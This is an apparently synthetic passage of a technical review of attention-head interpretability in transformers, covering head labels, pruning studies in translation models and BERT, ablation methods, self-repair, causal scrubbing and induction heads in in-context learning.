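| Bracket matching | A closing bracket, or "neither … nor" | The next token closes something opened earlier, with correct nesting |
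| Skip n-gram | "prevent … from" | The text matches a prepared list of phrases with gaps |
| N-gram | "Associated Press" | The text from the most attended token to the next token occurs in at least two of the collected cases |

Each head gets the label of the pattern that accounts for most of its tokens, even if that is less than half. As Wang and colleagues note, a head with 30% bracket matching, 10% skip n-grams, 20% n-grams and 40% unexplained would count as a bracket-matching head. They supplemented the program with manual inspection and arrived at this taxonomy:

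| Label | Heads |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.1, 0.4 |
| Current-token | 0.5 |
| Induction | 1.6, 1.7 |
| Multigram, mainly bracket matching | 0.7, 1.3, 1.5 |
| Multigram, other | 0.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 |

They use "multigram" for heads that have memorised common token sequences, with or without gaps. They distinguished the current-token head from the others by its attention pattern, but don't fully understand its role.

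The bracket-matching label fits some heads much better than others. The rule accounted for 98% of the tokens collected for head 1.5, 43.2% for head 1.3 and 23.4% for head 0.7. A single label also leaves out head 1.3's role in skip n-grams, which accounted for another 32.6% of its tokens, including abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A.".

For head 0.7, manual inspection suggested that many of the remaining tokens were either brackets the program had missed, such as unusual quotation marks, or similar patterns, such as capitalised text between blocks of spaces. Most of the others seemed to involve skip n-grams. Wang and colleagues say that almost all tokens for every head fit their categories by the end of training, though sometimes only after manual inspection. Manual inspection is weaker evidence than an automatic match, because a person who already knows the head's label can interpret a category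 more loosely to make a token fit.

The rules are also loose. The bracket test doesn't require the head to attend to the opening bracket, and a sequence needs to occur only twice in 1,000 tokens to count as an n-gram. Their order matters too, because the program could count a repeated phrase containing brackets as induction before it tests for brackets.

Even the 98% for head 1.5 describes only part of what the head does. The 1,000 tokens are the most extreme cases in a much larger set, and they include only tokens the head helps to predict, not those it makes harder to predict.

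A head's label can also change during training. Head 0.7 mattered for completing words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions" after 8,500 of 50,000 training steps. By the end, its 1,000 tokens included no such words.

### How many heads have a single role?

In 2024, researchers inspected all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that extract features. They trained one autoencoder per layer on the combined outputs of that layer's 12 heads. Each feature's vector has a section for each head, and the length of a section indicates roughly how strongly that head writes the feature.

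For every head, the researchers took the ten features with the longest sections and looked at texts on which those features were active. They called a head plausibly monosemantic if all ten seemed related, which was true of 14 heads (9.7%). Another eight had one or two exceptions, and four had features in exactly two groups. They concluded that more than 90% of the heads probably perform at least two tasks.

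In head 10.2, for example, the features concerned copying numbers and completing web addresses. The researchers tested both by zeroing each head in layer 10 on two sets of artificial texts, one with repeated digits and one with shortened links. Head 10.2 stood out on both sets. Using separate texts for each task partly avoids the problem with ablating polysemantic heads.

The 10% estimate is much less certain than a count of 14 out of 144 suggests. Ten features are a small sample, so a head that looks monosemantic may have other roles. A strict judge can also split one role into several. All ten features of head 5.10 raised the probability of words that suit the current topic. The researchers called the head polysemantic because some topics were unrelated, but acknowledged that it could equally be a general context head. As with the answer-selection head, the number of behaviours depends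 on how broad a description one accepts.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that discrete head names form a crude dictionary that obscures how heads are related, and that the names are less useful when heads have several roles. The autoencoder study supports this criticism even for heads that share a label. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, but 5.1 mostly responds when at least two preceding tokens match. When the researchers altered natural examples so that only one token matched, 5.1's induction score fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's stayed around 0.45.

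The inspection also agreed with some earlier labels. For instance, eight of the ten features of head 3.0 fitted its existing label of duplicate-token head. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) later tested this head on tokens that had not occurred before. The head's false positive rate was 100%, even with only five different tokens in the text, and this was no better than the rate for control heads. The paper therefore reclassified it as a head that attends to earlier text in general.

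That result means that attention from head 3.0 to earlier text is poor evidence that a token has been repeated. The older label could still be right, because a head that attends to duplicates must attend to other tokens when there are none.

### How much of one head does copy suppression explain?

In narrow tests, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small had looked like a head that suppresses names and like an anti-induction head. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues propose a single description of both behaviours in *Copy Suppression* (2023). If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and makes the model less likely to repeat the word. After "All's fair in love and", it suppresses a second "love", which helps the model predict "war". The head's target depends on what the model is about to predict, so a researcher can't identify it from the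 words and attention weights alone.

McDougall and colleagues measured precision by sampling from the 5% of tokens in a web corpus where removing the head did the most harm. They counted a case as copy suppression if the suppressed word was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten it suppressed most. In the sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions. But the top 5% of tokens account for only half of the head's total benefit to the model. If the matching cases have an average effect for this group, the test directly confirms copy suppression for only about 40% of that total benefit.

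For coverage, they removed everything from the head except copy suppression. They kept the contributions of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model considered likeliest to come next, and replaced the rest with averages. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the probability of the attended word itself. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The share explained is

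$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

where each D is the average divergence from the intact model. If removing the head's direct effect on the output gave a divergence of 0.010 and keeping only copy suppression gave 0.0023, the description would explain 77%. The actual result was 76.9%.

Coverage also depends on how the effect is measured. Copy suppression explains 82% of head 10.7's net effect on prediction error, but only 45% when increases and decreases don't cancel out. For example, removing a head might raise the error by 0.10 on one word and lower it by 0.06 on another, while keeping only the described behaviour changes the errors by +0.05 and −0.04. The average net change falls from 0.02 to 0.005, so the description explains 75% of it. The average absolute change falls from 0.08 to 0.045, so the description explains 44%. The difference matters for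 head 10.7 because it makes predictions worse almost as often as it improves them. The net figure is more relevant to why the head is useful, but the absolute figure better reflects how well the description accounts for its effect on single words.

McDougall and colleagues also applied the procedure to the other heads in the last three layers. It preserved more of the effect of head 10.7 than of any other head, but it preserved more than 50% of the effect of many others. Some of the 76.9% therefore probably reflects what the procedure preserves in any late head. If the baseline is 50%, copy suppression would explain 26.9 of the remaining 50 points, or about 54%.

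The procedure also keeps the head's real attention weights, so it doesn't test whether copy suppression explains how strongly the head attends to a word. When the researchers recalculated the weights only from how strongly the model was predicting each word, they recovered 25% of the effect. The share rose to 61% after they included related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted two adjustments for every token in the vocabulary.

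## Pruning and replacing heads in translation models and BERT

The first researchers to test whether models need their labelled heads used pruning, which means removing heads permanently, usually to make a model smaller. Most of this work dates from 2019 and 2020 and covers translation systems and BERT, so the percentages may not apply to current language models. The experimental designs are still useful, as are the explanations for why some results seem to conflict. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) still cites the finding that many heads are redundant.

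### Ranking and gating heads in a translation encoder

The translation models of Voita and colleagues have 48 encoder heads, eight in each of six layers. The researchers ranked the heads using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the score of the model's top prediction and works backwards, dividing the score among the units that produced it. If inputs of 6, 3 and 1 add up to a unit's value of 10, they receive 60%, 30% and 10% of that unit's relevance. A head's relevance is its share of the total for its layer, averaged over the words the model generates.

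In each layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the others, and many of these were positional. Voita and colleagues had devised the labels by looking mainly at high-relevance heads, which weakens this result as evidence for the labels.

Pruning was a more independent test. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and trained the encoder further with a penalty on open gates. A simple count of open gates changes in jumps, which training by small adjustments can't handle. They therefore made each gate g a random number between 0 and 1 with some probability of being exactly 0, and minimised

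$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and a larger λ closes more of them. Almost every gate ended up either open or closed, so the researchers could delete the heads with closed gates. They froze the decoder throughout so that it couldn't take over the encoder heads' roles.

BLEU measures translation quality from 0 to 100 by overlap with human translations. Removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by only 0.15 points for English–Russian news, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 points for subtitles.

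Voita and colleagues relabelled the remaining heads in the subtitle models. With 17 heads left, every type they had identified was still present, and they report that positional and syntactic heads were pruned last. Several heads shared some of the syntactic roles, so 17 heads chosen at random would probably include many of the types too. The survival of the rare-word type is more informative, because each full model had only one such head, and a random choice would keep it 35% of the time.

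However, these labels describe the heads after pruning. As the number of heads fell, some positional heads also began to track syntactic relations. The experiment therefore shows that a translation encoder with few heads still uses positional and syntactic attention, but it does not show that every surviving head had the same role before pruning.

### How much the choice of heads matters

A small loss after pruning doesn't show that the method chose the right heads. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) removed heads at random from similar translation models and then fine-tuned what was left. When they drew the heads from the whole model, removing 60% of the 144 encoder and decoder heads lowered BLEU by at most 0.15.

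The table compares these results with learned gates for English–Russian. The first two columns of results come from Voita and colleagues, and the last from Budhraja and colleagues. Each figure is the change in BLEU from that study's full model. The ranges cover several ways of splitting the random removals across layers and between encoder and decoder.

| Heads removed | Learned gates | Same layout, trained from scratch | Random removal, then fine-tuning |
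|---|---|---|---|
| About half | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 to +0.29 |
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 to −0.10 |
| 75% | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 to −0.61 |
| About 82% | −0.70 | −1.19 | −2.14 to −1.12 |

The two studies trained their models separately, and scores for random choices of heads with the same settings typically varied by about 0.2 BLEU, so small differences mean little. Learned gates have no clear advantage over a good random choice with up to 60% of heads removed, but the advantage is much clearer at 82%. A pruning experiment that removes only half of the heads is therefore a poor test of any label, because almost any selection would do well.

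Budhraja and colleagues also compared keeping heads in the layers that Voita and colleagues had found most important with removing heads from those layers. Keeping them gave better results at three of five pruning levels and worse results at the other two. They conclude that interpreting heads does not strongly inform pruning. But they selected heads by layer rather than by attention pattern, so their experiment doesn't test whether positional or syntactic labels predict importance.

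Removing a random half of BERT's heads reduced performance by less than one percentage point on average. Removing top layers was no better or worse than removing bottom layers, but removing middle layers did more harm in 14 of 16 comparisons. By contrast, *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) finds that heads in the higher layers of large language models are typically less important, so rules about which layers to prune may not carry over between models.

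The "trained from scratch" column shows that a model with few heads learns less well than one that starts with many and loses them later. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) reports a similar pattern. Removing up to three-quarters of the heads early in training reduced the Turkish–English score by only 0.1 BLEU on average, but removing them before training lowered quality. Heads that can be removed from a trained model may still have helped it learn.

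### Disabling heads in BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in fine-tuned BERT models one at a time, without further training. To disable a head, they gave every token in the input the same attention weight and left the rest of the head unchanged. On every task, disabling some heads improved the results. The largest gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on sentence similarity (STS-B) to 1.2 on paraphrases (MRPC).

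The 3.2-point gain that the paper highlights came from disabling all 12 heads in the first layer on RTE, a task about whether one sentence implies another. This was the best result among 84 combinations of layer and task, and the validation set had at most 1,000 examples, so the gain was at most 32 more correct answers. Picking the best result by luck can't explain all the gains, though, because disabling a random head also helped on average on MRPC and RTE.

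A head with equal attention weights still adds an average of the value vectors to the residual stream, which can be useful. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) describes two-layer models with completely even attention that learned to generate correctly nested brackets with over 99% accuracy. Kovaleva and colleagues' method therefore tests whether BERT depends on a head's learned attention pattern, not whether it depends on the head.

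The two most interpretable heads the researchers had found link words such as "agitated" to the person described. Disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any task, so by this test they were unimportant. Two other heads, 3.0 and 1.11, mattered for both STS-B and RTE. They attended strongly to words that appeared in both input sentences. This resembles the behaviour of a duplicate-token head, a type that the researchers' five classes don't include. BERT may have been solving these tasks partly by comparing the two sentences word by word.

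### Comparing the five classes with survival

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, compared pattern labels with survival under pruning directly. They fine-tuned BERT on nine language tasks, five times each, with a different random starting point for the final classification layer. To rank the heads, they used a score from *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019):

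$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

Here L(x) is the model's error on input x, and ξ_h multiplies the output of head h. It equals 1 when the head is intact and 0 when it is removed. The score estimates how much the error changes when the head becomes slightly weaker. Taking absolute values prevents helpful and harmful effects from cancelling out. Because the score measures only small changes, it can miss a head whose complete removal would do much more damage.

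Prasanna and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of heads and one feed-forward network at each step, then continued with heads alone and with feed-forward networks alone. They kept pruning as long as the model retained at least 90% of its original performance.

The surviving heads varied a lot between runs on the same task. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32. If half of the heads survive each run, two runs will agree about a head 50% of the time by chance, and these kappas correspond to about 58% to 66% agreement. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the method could have removed many of them in almost any order.

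The researchers picked out the heads that survived all five runs for a task and classified their attention patterns with a network trained on Kovaleva and colleagues' 400 labelled examples. The heterogeneous class, the one that might contain heads tracking grammar or meaning, had a correlation of only 0.015 with surviving every run. The correlation was 0.025 when they multiplied the attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues had proposed. The classifier's F1 scores were 0.81 and 0.74 on the two kinds of pattern, so labelling errors may have weakened the correlation but are unlikely to have hidden a strong one.

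This result concerns only one of the five labels. In the raw attention weights, block and vertical patterns were considerably more common among heads that survived every run than among BERT's heads as a whole, and many of the surviving heads had diagonal patterns. Survival was therefore somewhat related to pattern type, but not in the way researchers would expect if heterogeneous heads were the most important.

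Random sets of heads and feed-forward networks mostly performed as well as sets of the same size that pruning had kept. Even sets made up mainly of discarded parts averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks after retraining, about the same as older recurrent networks. These sets included some parts that pruning had kept, because the kept parts usually made up more than half of the model.

### Why the pruning results differ

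Voita and colleagues found that heads with recognisable roles survive pruning in translation models, whereas Prasanna and colleagues found almost no link in BERT between survival and heterogeneous patterns. These findings conflict partly because the two studies label heads differently. Heads that Voita and colleagues call positional would belong to the diagonal class in BERT, so their survival in translation models is consistent with the many diagonal heads that survive in BERT. Syntactic heads are harder to compare because none of the five BERT classes is specific to them.

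The models and tasks also differ. A translation model has to produce correct word order and agreement throughout a sentence, whereas BERT, already trained on other text, had to choose a label or score for each input. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that the BERT tasks may be easy enough to learn without much linguistic knowledge. They also allowed performance to fall by up to 10%, while Voita and colleagues' loss of 0.15 BLEU is about 0.5% of the full model's score.

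*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* suggests another reason, which it proposed to explain the conflict between Voita and colleagues and Kovaleva and colleagues. A head's importance seems to have little connection with its interpretability when the other heads stay fixed, but if they can adapt during pruning, the surviving heads tend to be interpretable. This conjecture may also apply to Prasanna and colleagues, who chose which heads to remove without retraining the others between steps.

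Neither approach measures a head's true importance. Suppose two heads do the same job, and a model's accuracy is 90% with either or both but 70% with neither. Disabling one at a time suggests that both are useless. Pruning with learned gates will probably keep one, but which one may depend on chance. If the model is retrained, the remaining heads can also learn a removed head's job. If quality recovers, the model can work without that head, but the original model may still have used it.

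A head's importance also depends on the rest of the model. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads from BERT, about 22% of the heads remained, but when they also pruned feed-forward networks, 49% did. They suggest that BERT relies more on its heads when it has fewer feed-forward networks.

It is less clear how far importance depends on the task. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) finds that BERT's important heads are strongly correlated between datasets for similar tasks. But in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, the paraphrase task MRPC shared fewer surviving heads with QQP, the other paraphrase task, than with MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another. The two studies measure importance differently, and such overlaps would also be harder to interpret if different heads survive in different runs.

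### Replacing learned heads with fixed patterns

Pruning a head tests whether a model can perform well without it. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) tested whether simple positional patterns can replace learned ones. They fixed the attention weights of seven of the eight heads in every encoder layer from the start of training. The eighth head's attention weights were still learned, as were the transformations that determine what information all eight heads output.

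Three fixed heads attend to the current, previous and next token. Two cover more distant words, one to the left and one to the right, and two cover the whole sentence, one with more weight towards its end and one towards its beginning. The weights in these broader patterns grow with the cube of the position. For the sixth token in a sentence, the head for the left-hand context gives the first four tokens weights of 0.01, 0.08, 0.27 and 0.64, which are the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 divided by their sum.

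| Encoder heads in each layer | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Eight learned | 25.02 | 30.99 |
| Seven fixed, one learned | 24.63 | 30.61 |
| One learned | 23.87 | 30.17 |

Fixing the seven heads lowered BLEU by about 0.4, which was not statistically significant. Using only one learned head was significantly worse than using eight. With much less training data (90,000 to 159,000 sentence pairs), the fixed patterns improved translation by 1.2 to 3.0 BLEU, probably because the model didn't have to learn them from few examples.

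The fixed heads also allow an unusually clear test of whether a correct positional label predicts importance, because their patterns are known exactly. Disabling the previous-token heads lowered BLEU by 3.05 for English–German and 3.26 for German–English. Disabling the current-token heads changed the scores by +0.12 and −0.04. Both labels are accurate, but only the previous-token heads matter much, perhaps because each token's own vector is already available in the residual stream.

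Raganato and colleagues show that positional attention is nearly sufficient for an encoder trained to use it. The rest of the model can adapt to fixed patterns during training, so learned heads in an ordinary translation model may still do more than attend by position. They also warn that purely local attention may make it harder to identify the right sense of an ambiguous word, though keeping one learned head helps.

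### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, regard pruning results as only weak evidence that a model needs syntactic heads. Disabling a component in a trained model may do damage just because other parts have become entangled with it, and it doesn't show whether the model needed that component to learn. They therefore changed how BERT learns by adding a term to its training error:

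$$L(x) = L_{\text{BERT}}(x) + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

D(x_i) contains the words that depend grammatically on word i, and γ is the largest attention weight between two linked words. A positive λ penalises this attention and a negative λ rewards it.

In ordinary training, BERT's errors fell sharply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Its heads began to track syntactic relations, and its grammatical judgement improved soon afterwards. Aoyama and Wilcox later saw the same sequence in Pythia. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, BERT's grammatical judgement did not show this improvement. This result is stronger evidence than the order of events that BERT needs syntactic attention to learn grammar.

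However, the penalty also discourages positional heads from attending to neighbours that happen to be grammatically linked. Suppression also made BERT worse at predicting hidden words in general, and this wider damage may partly explain the loss of grammatical ability. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would help to separate these explanations.

Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training improved BERT's predictions at first but made them worse later. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps led to better predictions than ordinary training, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer runs. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which appears after about 6,000 steps when they suppress syntactic attention. Among models trained normally from different random starting points, those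 with higher syntactic attention scores did not tend to have better grammatical ability.

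## Ablating labelled heads in generative language models

Researchers who study generative models usually remove heads while the model is running, without changing its weights. The other heads then cannot learn to take over the removed head's function, so the result shows more directly whether the trained model uses that head. The result still depends on what replaces the head's output, how later components react, and which other heads serve as a comparison.

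### What to put in place of a head's output

Ablation usually replaces a head's output with zero (zero ablation), its average over a set of reference texts (mean ablation) or its value on one other text (resample ablation). Zero may be far from the head's normal outputs, in which case later layers receive an input unlike any in training. Mean ablation removes only the part of the output that varies across the reference texts, so its effect depends on which texts are chosen.

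Every sentence in Wang and colleagues' study of Mary and John repeats a name. A head that signals the repetition produces much the same output each time, so its average output over these sentences still contains the signal. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They averaged separately for each sentence template, so that the word at a given position always had the same grammatical role.

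Suppose the repetition signal in an imaginary head's output has a strength of 2.0 on the test sentence. The four replacements below would change it by very different amounts:

| Replacement | Signal afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.0 |
| Average over sentences that repeat a name | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Average over sentences with three names | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| Output on one sentence with three names | −0.2 | −2.2 |

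A researcher who used the average over sentences that repeat a name would conclude that the head hardly matters.

Resampling keeps the replacement realistic but also brings in content from the other text. If a name-copying head's output is replaced with its output on a sentence about Anna, the model becomes more likely to predict "Anna", and a measure of overall prediction error counts this as damage from losing the head. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 in the intact model.

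The choice of ablation method doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) used mean ablation and report that their findings held when they instead replaced head outputs with zeros or with the outputs of other randomly chosen heads.

All these methods measure a head's total effect, including its effect on later heads. Path patching isolates one route, for example from a head straight to the prediction. Wang and colleagues do this in four steps:

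1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with other names, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again with all heads fixed at their original outputs, except the head under study, which gets its output from the changed sentence. The feed-forward networks recompute as usual.
3. Record what arrives at the chosen destination, such as the query of a later head or the final residual stream.
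4. Run the original sentence once more, insert the recorded value at the destination and let everything after it respond.

Because the other heads are fixed in step 2, the change can't reach the destination through them.

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in small models without feed-forward networks while keeping all attention patterns as they were in the intact run, which makes the effects of removing heads nearly additive. The method suits induction heads, which copy a token into the prediction. It would understate the importance of a previous-token head, because an induction head that relies on it to attend to the right place would still attend there after its removal.

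### Self-repair

Self-repair means that later components compensate for a head's removal. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy "Mary" into the prediction (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching on the damaged model showed that other heads now contributed much more. The researchers picked the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four already behaved like the removed heads, but the rest were more varied. For example, two attended equally to both names, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

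Heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit of the right answer, "Mary", lowered it less after the removal, and 10.7 began to raise it. Copy suppression would explain part of this, because 10.7 has less to suppress once the copying heads are removed.

Wang and colleagues suspect that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this. Because backup heads can compensate for ablated ones, a 5% loss doesn't show that the three copying heads contributed little. Path patching is less prone to this problem because it prevents other heads from responding before the change reaches its destination.

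### Labelled heads in the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction to find which heads the name-copying heads depend on. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) make the name-copying heads attend less to "John" by passing on the signal that duplicate-token and induction heads write at the second "John". The induction heads in turn depend on previous-token heads. The full circuit, the set of heads that together perform the task, has 26 heads.

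The researchers replaced all heads outside the circuit with averages, then removed groups of heads inside it. The table gives the logit difference that remained after the removal and the higher value after they put one head of the group back.

| Group | Heads | All removed | One head put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 | 1.75 (2.2), 2.28 (4.11) |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.90 (0.1), 1.66 (0.10), 1.05 (3.0) |
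| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.97 | 2.12 (5.5), 1.46 (6.9) |

Each group clearly matters, although the exact losses are uncertain. The paper reports that the complete circuit reaches 87% of the model's score of 3.56, or about 3.1, but another entry in the same results implies 2.62.

The researchers identified these heads by their effects and then scored them on repeated random tokens, so the scores are a fairly independent check of the labels. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 have the two highest previous-token scores in the model. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 are among the top three for duplicate tokens, and 5.5 and 6.9 are among the top five for induction.

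The scores can also miss heads that the circuit uses and pick out heads that it doesn't. Head 0.10 helps more than 3.0 when put back, yet it doesn't stand out on the duplicate-token test. On web text it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to an earlier copy when that token is a repeated name. A test on random tokens would rarely reveal this. By contrast, the circuit doesn't include head 5.1, the induction head that mainly responds when at least two preceding tokens match. In these sentences only the repeated name matches, which may be why the head contributes little.

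Absence from the circuit is weak evidence that a head has no role, even on this task. The researchers searched for combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and the largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Heads outside the circuit must therefore be able to contribute much of the logit difference when certain other heads are removed.

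The label "induction head" is also misleading because it suggests that these heads contribute a copy of the token after the first "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs that pointed to a different position. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they did the same to the four steering heads. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8% of that fall. The later heads therefore use the position of the first "John" much more than the name itself.

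If the model rules out "John" because it is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. The researchers added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the increase. The results support this explanation of the model's behaviour but don't identify the heads responsible.

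### Causal scrubbing of two induction heads

An ablation can show that induction heads matter without showing that the standard account of how they work is correct. Researchers at Redwood Research tested that account on heads 1.5 and 1.6 of the two-layer model from the Dursley example. Their method, causal scrubbing, applies resample ablation to everything that is unimportant under the account being tested. If the account is right, the model's predictions should hardly get worse.

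They tested the model on web text, only at tokens where induction tends to be useful. Replacing the outputs of the two heads with outputs from other texts raised the prediction error from 0.160 to 0.213. If scrubbing under some account gives an error of L, the account recovers

$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

of the heads' effect. The standard account makes a separate claim about each input to an induction head. The query comes only from the current token, the key only from what the previous-token head wrote about the preceding token, and the value only from the attended token itself. Testing all three claims together gave an error of about 0.194, so the account recovered 35%.

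The researchers then made the account more complex in three cumulative steps. The table shows the percentage recovered when they tested each claim alone and all the claims together.

| Account | Query | Key | Value | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds what all first-layer heads write when they attend as they do on average | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
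| Treats heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 as if they always attended to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

Leaving the previous-token head and these three heads completely intact recovered 91%, but that version says less about what the heads do.

The query was the weakest part of the standard account, and head 0.2 shows why a pattern label can mislead. This head looks like a duplicate-token head because it often attends to earlier copies of the current token. At "Democratic", for instance, it attends to every earlier "Democratic" in the text. But in the first layer of this model, all copies of a token have the same vector, so attending to an earlier copy produces the same output as attending to the current token. The induction heads can use this output as information about the current token, but it doesn't indicate whether that token is a repeat.

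Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a lower figure for the standard account because they used a stricter test. It included tokens where induction isn't useful and measured the change on individual examples.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information from its prompt without any change to its weights. Induction heads are an obvious candidate for the mechanism behind it. Three studies have tested this by ablating them, and their results seem to disagree.

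Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. They measured how much lower a model's prediction error is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. For small models without feed-forward networks, they rate the evidence that induction heads produce most of this improvement as strong and causal. For large models, they rate it as medium and only correlational.

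Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much a model's error falls between the 50th and 500th tokens, and this measure can rise when the model gets worse. Suppose the error falls from 3.0 to 2.6, an improvement of 0.4. If removing a head raises these errors to 3.5 and 2.8, the improvement grows to 0.7. They found that ablating most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. They explain that some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of the language or the earlier text. When an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text reduces the error by more.

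Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured the accuracy of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on tasks that the models have to learn from a few examples in the prompt. In the letter task, sequences such as "X H X H" have the label "Foo" and random sequences have the label "Bar". In the word tasks, the label depends on the kinds of words in a pair, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

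They picked the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on random tokens and replaced their outputs with averages. One per cent is about 10 heads in Llama and 23 in InternLM. As a control, they removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Prompts contained ten examples for tasks with two labels and twenty for tasks with four.

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
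|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

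Guessing gives 50% on tasks with two labels, so Llama loses nearly everything it learned from the letter examples. Removing a random 3% of Llama's heads lowers its score on the letter task by 11.6 points, so not all of the 39.8-point loss can be attributed to induction.

Results on ordinary language tasks were less uniform. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy improves when a prompt includes ten examples instead of none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of Llama's heads reduced this improvement by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. When the task was to detect hate speech, removing induction heads from Llama did no more harm than removing random heads.

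Crosbie and Shutova also tried to show that the attention pattern itself matters. They kept the heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed a token of the same kind as the current one. In Llama, this usually did about as much damage as removing the heads, or somewhat less. In InternLM, it often did more. With 3% of heads blocked, accuracy on repeated letters fell to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% with the same heads removed. They take this as a sign that the heads depend on the induction pattern. Another likely reason for the damage is that a blocked head's attention weights still sum to 1, so it attends to other tokens and writes misleading information.

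The blocked tokens also include the labels in the examples. Any head that helps the model learn the task from its prompt probably has to read those labels, whether it finds them by prefix matching or another way. So blocking these tokens shows that the heads read the labels, but not how they find them.

### Separating induction heads from function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with heads that carry a function vector, a compact summary of the task that the prompt demonstrates, such as giving a word's opposite. To score a head, they averaged its output over prompts with correct examples. They then inserted this average into runs on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The score measures a head's effect, without using its attention pattern.

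The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families. It labelled the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. In seven models, no head had both labels, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores were still related. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

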